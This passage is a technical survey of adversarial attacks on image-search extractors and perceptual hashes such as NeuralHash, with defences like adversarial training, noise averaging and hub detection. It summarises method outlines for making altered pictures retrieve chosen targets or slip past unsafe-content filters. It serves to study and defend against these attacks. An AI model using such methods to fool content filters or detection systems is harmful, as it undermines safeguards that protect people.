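Each entry of the matrix $J_B J_A^\top$ is the inner product of a row of $J_B$ with a row of $J_A$. If the two networks respond to unrelated pixel patterns, these rows are nearly at right angles, so the entries are close to zero. The perturbation then hardly moves the engine's vector in the intended direction, even if it moves the attacker's vector to the target.

A label carries over between networks more easily than features do. Two classifiers trained on the same classes both have a score for "tower", and patterns that raise it in one often raise it somewhat in the other. The attacker only has to raise the score enough to cross a boundary. A concealed query has to get all the features nearly right, and nothing in training makes AlexNet's seventeenth feature correspond to any particular feature of VGG16.

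A partly successful attack is also less useful in a search. A transferred perturbation that moves the query's features only part of the way towards the target's can spoil the results for a flower query without retrieving the tower. The 2026 attacks on GPT-4o and other commercial image-description models transferred much better than the flower example, but they only had to make the model describe the target picture, not reproduce its list of neighbours.

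### Targeted transfer to hash codes

Some large collections store each picture as a short string of bits, called a hash code. The system compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ, and returns every stored picture within a fixed distance of the query. This distance is the same in both directions, so the disagreement between target-centric and query-centric rankings does not arise. An altered picture that retrieves the target will also appear when someone searches with the target, so an attacker can plant it in the collection and wait for such a search.

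In *You See What I Want You to See*, Xiao and Wang (2021) tested targeted attacks on such systems, using six networks and pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The engine returned pictures within 5 bits of the query, and an attack succeeded if the altered picture retrieved at least ten pictures of the target's class. This goal is looser than a concealed query's, because any ten pictures of the class will do. The attacks could also change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255.

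In a preliminary test, attack images made on a ResNet152 got a ResNet50 classifier to output the chosen label in at most about 10% of cases, but hash attacks between the same two networks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Most hash codes belong to no stored picture, and a transferred picture tends to get one of these unused codes. With 64-bit codes, only about one code in two trillion differs from a given target in at most 5 bits.

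Some pairs of pictures were much easier to attack than others. Xiao and Wang call a pair vulnerable if their codes differ by 6 to 18 bits on the attacker's own network before the attack. An attacker can check this and choose the carrier accordingly. In one case, an advertisement for drinks was closest to pictures of lotion, because most of those also contained bottles. Choosing a carrier this way makes the attack easier partly because the carrier already resembles the target, so it is little use to someone who wants to hide the subject.

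Xiao and Wang also developed an attack that makes its perturbations more robust:

1. Add several samples of random noise to the altered picture.
2. Adjust the perturbation so that the picture's code is close to the target's both with and without the noise.
3. Repeat for several noise strengths and keep the result that tolerates the most noise.

They reasoned that a picture that still matches after such changes lies in a larger matching region of pixel space, which is more likely to overlap with another network's matching region. The table compares the method's results with those of two older methods, averaged over pairs of different networks.

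| Attack | Classifier gives the chosen label | Hash attack, ordinary pairs | Hash attack, vulnerable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.9% | 0.5% | 11.1% |
| Varied inputs with momentum | 4.2% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Robust to added noise | 4.7% | 1.8% | 16.9% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the label tests used eight networks and random targets, while the hash tests separated vulnerable pairs from ordinary ones. For ordinary pairs, attacks on labels seem to transfer about two to five times as often as attacks on hashes. Attacks transferred better between networks of the same family. The noise-robust method succeeded for 24.5% of vulnerable pairs and 14.4% of ordinary ones from ResNet152 to ResNet101, but for only 4.7% and 0% from ResNet101 to DenseNet161.

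Later methods reportedly transfer better by aiming for the target picture's content instead of its exact code. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) reports that attacks made for one code length worked about as well for another on the same network design. Attacks made on AlexNet and tested on VGG11 raised the targeted score, a version of mAP that counts pictures with the target's label as relevant, by 8.84 points. An older method tested in the same paper raised it by 0.47.

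*DiffHash* (2025) guides its attack with a text description of the target image. In its comparison across five networks, unaltered pictures scored 6.7 to 8.7, pictures altered by the 2021 method scored 42.2 to 49.1, and pictures altered by the new method scored 61.1 to 67.3. The 2021 method's gain was much larger in this comparison than in its own AlexNet test, so the results evidently depend heavily on the setup. If the measure is again the targeted score, these results show that a picture's subject can carry over, but not that one photograph's exact neighbours can.

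### Estimating the gradient from search results

An attacker without the engine's weights can also estimate a gradient by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. In the one-pixel network from the first section, raising the pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.4356. Dividing the increase in loss by 0.01 gives an estimated gradient of 7.56, close to the true value of 7.2.

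For a whole picture, attackers usually change all the pixels at once in a random direction and compare the loss before and after. They learn little from each query, because in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions nearly every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Search engines are even harder to attack this way because they return a list of pictures instead of a loss.

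*QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs a loss from the list of results. The first original result gets about half the total weight, the next about a quarter, and so on. Each original result still on the list after the attack adds its original weight multiplied by the weight of its new position. The original first result adds about 0.25 if it stays first, about 0.06 if it falls to third, and nothing if it drops off the list. The loss reaches zero when none of the original top 16 results remains, and the attack then counts as successful.

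The attackers train a substitute network on the engine's search results to find better directions than random ones. They submit one picture, choose ten of the results as new queries, choose ten results from each of those, and repeat once more, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. Whenever the engine ranks one picture above another, the substitute learns to place the query closer to the higher-ranked one. The attackers then take a direction from the substitute's gradients, test it on the real engine, and move the picture forwards or backwards along it, depending on whether the loss rose or fell.

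The table shows the results with at most 200 queries per picture and changes of up to about 13 levels out of 255. The random-direction version also used a simpler loss that gives all results equal weight.

| Collection | Random directions succeeded | QAIR succeeded | Average queries for QAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1% | 69% | 93 |
| Online products | 48% | 90% | 35 |
| Clothes | 31% | 92% | 35 |

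The substitute requires 1,111 queries on top of these averages, but it can be reused for every later picture. It may not need the engine's data. With the simpler loss, directions from a standard ImageNet network gave success rates of 32%, 81% and 78% on the three collections, compared with 37%, 84% and 84% for the trained substitute.

On the bird photographs, the best attack that used a substitute without correction from the engine cut the share of queries with a correct first result from 61% to 20%. QAIR cut it to 16%. Most of the damage therefore came from transfer, which agrees with the earlier finding that moving a vector away from its neighbours takes little precision.

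Repeated queries almost always fail when the attacker has a target. Xiao and Wang adapted a strong query-based classifier attack to hash search and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. On all three networks, the non-targeted version succeeded more than 98% of the time and the targeted version at most 0.7%. Once the altered picture's code reaches an empty part of the code space, the engine returns nothing, and the attacker cannot tell which direction leads to the target. Targeted attacks might do better against an engine that always returns its nearest pictures, because the attacker would have results to compare.

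### Training with full access and attacking without it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, attack systems that decide whether two pictures match, such as whether the same person made two marks on ballot papers. They train a generator using the target system's gradients, then run it on new pictures without further access to the system. They describe the second stage as black-box, but the generator has already learned from the network it attacks. The result therefore shows how easily an attacker can reuse what the generator learned through full access, but not how well an attack would work without that access.

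The system compares vectors of 64 numbers by cosine similarity. On 394 pairs of ballot marks, its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6% when the generator altered both pictures in each pair by up to 16 levels. Half the pairs were true matches, so a system that rejected every pair would score about 50%.

Separating matching pictures was much easier than bringing different ones together. Converted from the paper's scaled scores, the average cosine similarity of matching pairs fell from 0.70 to −0.17, while that of non-matching pairs rose only from 0.04 to 0.23. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that non-matching pairs ended up more similar on average than matching ones. The non-matching pairs were still far less similar than matching pairs had been before the attack.

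The paper also tested attackers with less access on the same system. Pictures optimised on a substitute network lowered accuracy to 73.6%. A query-based attack used about 430 queries per pair and lowered it only to 91.9%. The paper lists an overall success rate of 65.6% for the query-based attack, but accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, so that rate probably uses a different definition of success.

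### Deployed systems and laboratory copies

In August 2021, Apple proposed checking photographs on users' devices for known child sexual abuse material before the photographs were uploaded to iCloud. The proposal relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, which is a short code designed to stay the same when a picture is edited slightly. NeuralHash computes 128 features with a neural network and turns them into 96 bits.

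That month, a programmer published what appeared to be a working copy of NeuralHash. Within hours, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone else claimed a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same code. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues then studied collisions systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), using a copy extracted from a Mac that gave them full access to the network. As a harmless stand-in for the real database, they used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs. They altered 10,000 other pictures and obtained collisions for about 90%, often with changes that were hard to notice.

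Each picture only had to match the stored code closest to its own, so the 90% does not apply to arbitrary pairs. But all 96 bits had to match, which is a stricter standard than a high cosine similarity.

Apple told the news site Motherboard that the copy was a generic version, not the final one. 9to5Mac reported that Apple also pointed to further safeguards. Nothing would happen until an account had 30 matches. Apple would then check the pictures on its servers with a second, secret hashing algorithm, and people would review them. According to Apple's documentation, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, the second algorithm was meant to reject pictures altered to cause false matches.

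The laboratory results support part of this response. An attacker who can't examine the second hash has to rely on perturbations transferring from the first, and the VGG16 test and the hash experiments suggest that most targeted perturbations would fail. The failure rate would depend on how closely the second network resembles the first, which nobody outside Apple could measure.

The claim that the copy was not the final version is less reassuring. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected that if collisions existed for the copy, they would also exist for the version Apple activated. The full-access experiments support his view, since local inversion has worked on many networks. A picture made for the copy might stop working after an update, but someone who obtained the new weights could probably make another.

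Researchers can use a laboratory copy to identify a weakness in a network design and measure how much they must change an image's pixels to exploit it. How often an attack would succeed on the live service remains unknown, because the service may resize pictures differently, use newer weights, combine several checks or limit the number of queries.

Keeping the algorithm secret may not be enough to prevent collisions. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports black-box collisions in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. To deceive a service that has other checks, an attacker would still need more than a hash collision.

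Tests on a live service include all its hidden steps, but make it harder to tell what caused the result. Li and colleagues ran QAIR against Bing Visual Search with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and report a success rate of 98% after an average of 33 queries. In an index as large as Bing's, many pictures may be almost equally close to a query, so even a small change to the query could replace the top results. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would show how much of the effect came from the attack. The engine has probably changed since 2021. The test was non-targeted, so it does not show whether an altered picture of a flower could make Bing return pictures of a tower.

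## Whether defences make the inversion harder

A search engine's operator can defend it by retraining the extractor, averaging the extractor's output over random noise, filtering pictures before extracting features, or looking for suspicious queries and stored items. A defence makes local inversion harder if it forces the attacker to change a picture more visibly to bring its vector to the target. Some defences only appear to do this, because they stop back-propagation from finding small changes that would still work.

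Rounding every feature to the nearest tenth makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, as it is for the codebook entries that Li and Shang attacked, so an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. But the picture is as easy to alter as before, and an attacker can get a useful direction again by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it.

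### Training the extractor on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, engineers attack the current version of the network and adjust its weights so that the same kind of attack does less damage. Kira and colleagues did this with two released place-recognition models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take four photographs of each of 20 places, and use the first photograph of each place as a query.
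2. Find the photograph of the same place whose vector is farthest from the query's, and the five photographs of other places whose vectors are nearest.
3. Alter the query in five gradient steps, by at most 4 levels out of 255 per colour value, to move its vector away from the right place and towards the wrong ones.
4. Compute the loss and adjust all the network's weights to lower it.

The loss has three terms:

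$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + L_{\text{rank}} + \|f(x+r)-f_0(x)\|^2 .$$

The first is the loss originally used to train the model, applied to unaltered photographs. The second is low when the altered query is closer to the farthest photograph of the right place than to the wrong places. The third, called the anchor, keeps the altered query's vector near the vector that $f_0$, a frozen copy of the original network, computes for the unaltered query.

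Adversarial training can also make the extractor useless by leading it to give every picture nearly the same vector. No perturbation can then move a vector far, but the search can no longer tell pictures apart. *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* calls this collapse a notorious problem. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) avoids it by altering the training pictures only up to a set difficulty, but according to the Collapse-Aware paper, this limit makes the extractor less robust. Kira and colleagues train for one round without attacks, then increase the attack strength over the next five. They stop if the network keeps, on average, fewer than 15% of the original ten nearest neighbours.

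The table shows how often SuperVLAD ranked a correct place first. Before adversarial training, it never did so under attack at either strength.

| Test collection | No attack, before training | No attack, after training | Attack of 2 levels, after training | Attack of 4 levels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3% | 90.7% | 76.4% | 50.1% |
| MSLS | 68.9% | 59.4% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
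| SPED | 90.0% | 68.9% | 45.1% | 22.4% |
| Nordland | 85.7% | 68.7% | 24.7% | 3.7% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by under 2 points on Pitts30k but by 17 to 21 points on SPED and Nordland, where the season and lighting differ greatly from those in the training photographs. Some of this loss comes from the extra training, since a copy trained for as long without attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland. Kira and colleagues chose the final version by allowing a loss of at most 5 points on a validation collection, but that limit did not hold on SPED or Nordland.

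Much of the balance between accuracy and robustness depends on the anchor. SuperVLAD adversarially trained with a simpler ranking loss and no anchor averaged 61.7% without an attack, compared with 71.9% for the anchored version, but it scored higher under attacks of 4 levels, at 32.0% compared with 22.8%.

The training increased the change needed to spoil a search. A change of one level defeated the original models almost completely, but the anchored models still found some correct places at 4 levels. At 8 levels, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 6.4%. In the viewer test described earlier, people spotted only about a quarter of the pictures altered at that limit, so the defence does not force a non-targeted attacker to make changes that most people would notice.

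Four checks on SuperVLAD suggest that this robustness doesn't come from a hidden gradient:

- Attacks with 20 and 100 steps gave nearly the same results.
- On MSLS, using 500 steps or three different starting points did not lower the accuracy further.
- A very large limit of about 32 levels reduced the accuracy to zero.
- Accuracy never rose when the attacker could change the pixels more.

If the gradient had been misleading, a longer search or a new starting point would probably have found more successful changes. Kira and colleagues did not try attacks that avoid the defended network's gradient, such as transfer from another network. Their attack also counted any wrong place as a success, so the results do not show how closely an attacker could match a chosen vector.

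### When the perturbation starts to show the target

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct evidence on local inversion. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet photographs, some normally and some adversarially. They then altered one photograph to match another's features, which is the same optimisation that a concealed query needs.

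With the normally trained network, the inversion consistently got close to the target's features while keeping the picture close to the original. With the adversarially trained network, it got close only when allowed a much larger perturbation than the network had met in training, and the altered picture then looked like the target. Some of the target's recognisable visual features appeared even under a tight limit, when the feature vectors still matched poorly.

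The search reached the target's features once the limit was loose enough, which is evidence against a hidden gradient. An inconspicuous solution may still exist, because a gradient search can miss one.

The linear approximation may explain this. Adversarial training penalises small pixel changes that move the features a long way, so it should reduce the largest singular values of the Jacobian. In the three-pixel example, reducing the strong feature's response from 2 to 0.2 would raise the pixel change needed to close its gap from 0.1 to 1, which is the whole range from black to white. The shortest perturbation is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so it will resemble edges and parts of objects instead of noise if the rows do.

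Newer extractors behave similarly. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a plain grey image and optimised it so that its vector would match a photograph's. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but with adversarially trained CLIP it had recognisably the same content as the photograph.

Their training method comes closer to defending against targeted attacks than a method based on rankings does. For each training picture, it searches for the perturbation of at most 4 levels that moves the vector farthest from its original position, and then trains the network to undo that movement. If this worked perfectly, no perturbation within the limit could bring a flower's vector close to a tower's.

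The training also didn't always reduce accuracy. On NIGHTS, a collection of human judgements about which of two pictures is more similar to a third, one CLIP model's choices matched people's 85.1% of the time before the training and 91.1% after it. Under attacks of 4 levels, the match rate rose from 0% to 71.8%. This does not contradict the losses in place recognition, because judging overall similarity is a different task from finding a particular building.

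Croce and colleagues also tested a filter that detects unsafe pictures by retrieving similar ones. Attackers tried to make unsafe pictures pass as safe with changes of up to 8 levels. The filter stayed 75% accurate with the adversarially trained CLIP, but its accuracy fell below 40% with the other extractors. This attack must move an unsafe picture's vector close to those of safe pictures, but it can be any safe picture, which is easier than matching one particular picture's vector.

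Other researchers have inverted features with trained networks instead of a gradient search. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs detailed pictures from class scores and examines how robust training losses affect what those scores contain. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) uses robust networks to generate pictures. These reconstructions don't have to stay close to a carrier image, so they don't show how much a flower photograph must change to match a tower.

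If a perturbation has to contain recognisable parts of the target, the consequences depend on the attacker's purpose. A flower image altered to retrieve pictures of a tower no longer conceals the query if the tower is visible in it. Someone planting a false match would have more trouble getting it past a human reviewer. Someone who only wants a pirated photograph to escape a filter has no target to reveal, though a robust extractor may still force them to damage the picture more.

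### A defended search extractor under a targeted attack

Few tests of defended image-search extractors use attacks aimed at a chosen target. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) calls defence in this field "mostly uncharted" and proposes an Empirical Robustness Score to compare systems. A supplementary table to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives this score for defended extractors on bird photographs, along with the results of individual attacks. The column headed TMA gives the cosine similarity reached by what is apparently the targeted mismatch attack of Tolias and colleagues.

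| Result on bird photographs | Standard version of the defence | Version trained on stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first result without an attack | 38.0% | 34.8% |
| Similarity under the apparent targeted attack (lower is better) | 0.567 | 0.934 |
| Overall robustness score (higher is better) | 32.4 | 36.1 |

A similarity of 0.567 corresponds to a distance of 0.93 between unit vectors, while 0.934 corresponds to only 0.36. The version with the better overall score therefore did much worse on the measure that matters for local inversion. Training on stronger attacks may have moved all the vectors closer together, in which case the similarity was already high before the attack. The starting similarity is needed to tell how much of the match the attack produced. Either way, a score averaged over many attacks can hide a weakness to this one.

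### Averaging the features over random noise

Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, prove a guarantee that holds against every perturbation up to a calculable size, whatever method the attacker uses, so it cannot depend on a hidden gradient. Their system adds Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture, extracts a vector from each and averages the vectors:

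$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[f(x+z)] .$$

Two slightly different pictures produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so their averages must be close. If the original vectors have length 1, Wu and colleagues show that

$$\|\bar f(x+r)-\bar f(x)\| \le 4\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|r\|}{2\sigma}\right)-2 ,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $t$. This gives the averaged extractor a known Lipschitz constant, which ordinary deep networks lack.

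Let $m$ be the query's distance to the nearest stored picture of a wrong class minus its distance to the nearest one of the right class. If the query's vector moves by less than $m/2$, the first result still belongs to the right class. Combining this with the bound gives the guaranteed radius:

$$\|r\| < 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac m8\right) .$$

The guarantee covers only the class of the first result, so the second and later results may be anything. Within the radius, an attacker cannot make a tower the first result for a flower query, but might be able to bring a chosen picture of another flower to the top.

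Wu and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and four noise strengths. The table gives the results of their formula for a margin of 0.4 and for the largest possible margin, 2, which occurs only if the right and wrong pictures have exactly opposite vectors.

| Noise σ | Noise in levels out of 255 | Radius for a margin of 0.4 | Largest possible radius | Largest radius spread evenly over all colour values |
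|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 levels |
| 0.25 | 64 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.22 levels |
| 0.5 | 128 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.44 levels |
| 1 | 255 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.89 levels |

Even the largest radius allows less than one level of change per colour value across the whole picture. Viewers in the experiment by Sen and colleagues noticed an adversarial pattern on a macaw at about 2 levels, or a length of 3.0 at this picture size. The guarantee therefore covers only changes that people would be unlikely to see. A concealed query with a typical change of 34 levels would have a length of about 52.

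The same bound implies that local inversion needs a perturbation of length at least 1.68*σ* to move an averaged vector by 1.2. At the strongest noise setting, that is about 1.1 levels per colour value. The real minimum may be much higher, but Wu and colleagues tested the guaranteed radius, not a targeted attack on the averaged extractor. An attacker could try such an attack by averaging the gradient over noisy copies in the same way.

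The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to get a guarantee that holds with 99% confidence, which took about three minutes per picture on one graphics processor. The stored pictures need averaged vectors too, so preparing a collection of a million at this rate would take one such processor almost six years. Stronger noise increases the radius but lowers ordinary retrieval accuracy. Training the extractor on noisy pictures reduces this loss.

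### Resizing, blurring and compression

An operator can resize, blur or compress every query before extracting its features. These steps remove fine detail, including much of the perturbation, and work well against an attacker who hasn't planned for them. When Tolias and colleagues shrank pictures to 512 pixels, their concealed queries scored lower, but they recovered part of the drop by including blurring in the attack's loss function.

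An attacker who knows the operator's processing, $P$, can include it in the loss and minimise $\|f(P(x))-z_t\|^2$. Resizing and blurring are weighted averages of pixels, so back-propagation passes through them. Optimisation then tends to produce patterns that survive $P$. Even a shrunken picture has far more colour values than the extractor has features.

JPEG compression includes rounding, which hides the gradient as described at the start of this section. Attackers can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation during optimisation, then check the result with real compression. If the operator randomises the size or blur for each query, attackers can average the loss over many random choices.

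Processing can still make the attack harder, because it removes some of the pixel patterns the attacker can use. If a blur reduces fine stripes to a third of their strength, an attacker who keeps using them must change pixels by 15 levels instead of 5. Broader patterns lose less, but the extractor may respond to them more weakly, so they may also need a larger change. However, people notice smooth changes less easily than grain. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the result is more visible, and no published test found so far measures this for a targeted search attack that includes the operator's processing in its loss.

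### Looking for altered queries

A detector tries to reject the pictures that inversion produces, without making the inversion itself harder. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) addresses the detection of individual pictures in image search. The vector alone may reveal little, since Sabour and colleagues found that vectors copied from a target look like ordinary members of its neighbourhood. A detector could instead look for noise in the pixels, or check whether blurring the picture moves its vector unusually far. An attacker who knows the check could add it to the loss.

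False alarms matter because altered queries are probably rare. If one query in 10,000 is altered and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms for every altered query it could catch.

Other detectors flag sequences of similar queries, which an attacker produces when estimating a gradient from search results. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested such detectors on the first 50 queries from each attack and on harmless sequences, such as copies of one picture with different random noise added. Blacklight, an older detector based on picture similarity, flagged every sequence of very similar pictures, including harmless ones. Making it less sensitive reduced the false alarms but also let more attacks through.

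*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports the same problem with a camera that stays still for a second and sends nearly identical pictures. Its own method analyses how queries cluster over time. Its tests include attacks adapted to evade detection, which makes them stronger than tests with an uninformed attacker, but they concern repeated queries. Someone who knows the extractor can optimise a concealed query on their own computer and submit it once, leaving no sequence to detect.

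### Looking for stored items that match too many queries

A hub is a stored item that appears in the results for many unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* cites an experiment in which one hub, made using 100 random queries, was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) found that methods for reducing natural hubs did not work against hubs aimed at a particular concept.

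*Adversarial Hubness Detector* runs up to 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results. It compares each count with the median, which a few extreme hubs hardly affect. It also gives a higher score to items retrieved by queries on many unrelated topics, because an ordinary item usually matches queries about its own subject.

On two picture collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items were nine hubs and one false alarm. The top 20 included all ten hubs and ten false alarms, or about 0.2% of the ordinary items. The paper also claims to find all the hubs by checking 0.1% of the items, which can't be right for these collections, because 0.1% is only about five items.

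A larger test for false alarms ran the detector on a million ordinary text passages. None scored above 10, while planted hubs in the other collections had scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have produced no false alarms in this test, but the comparison holds only if hubs planted among a million passages would score as highly as in the much smaller collections.

Hubs confined to one topic were harder to find. When 15 harmless general hubs competed with ten topic-specific malicious ones, none of the malicious hubs were among the highest-scoring items. The detector found all ten when it used only queries about their topic, but an operator has to know or guess which topic to check.

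The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could make a weaker hub that appears in fewer results, or limit the hub to a narrow topic. The tests also optimised the hubs' vectors directly instead of altering pictures, so some of these vectors may not match any picture. A picture altered within a limit on visible change might be a less extreme hub, and so less harmful but harder to detect.

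A picture altered to match one tower's vector appears for roughly the same queries as the tower does. Its count therefore looks normal, and a detector that searches for hubs, or unusually popular items, has no basis for flagging it.
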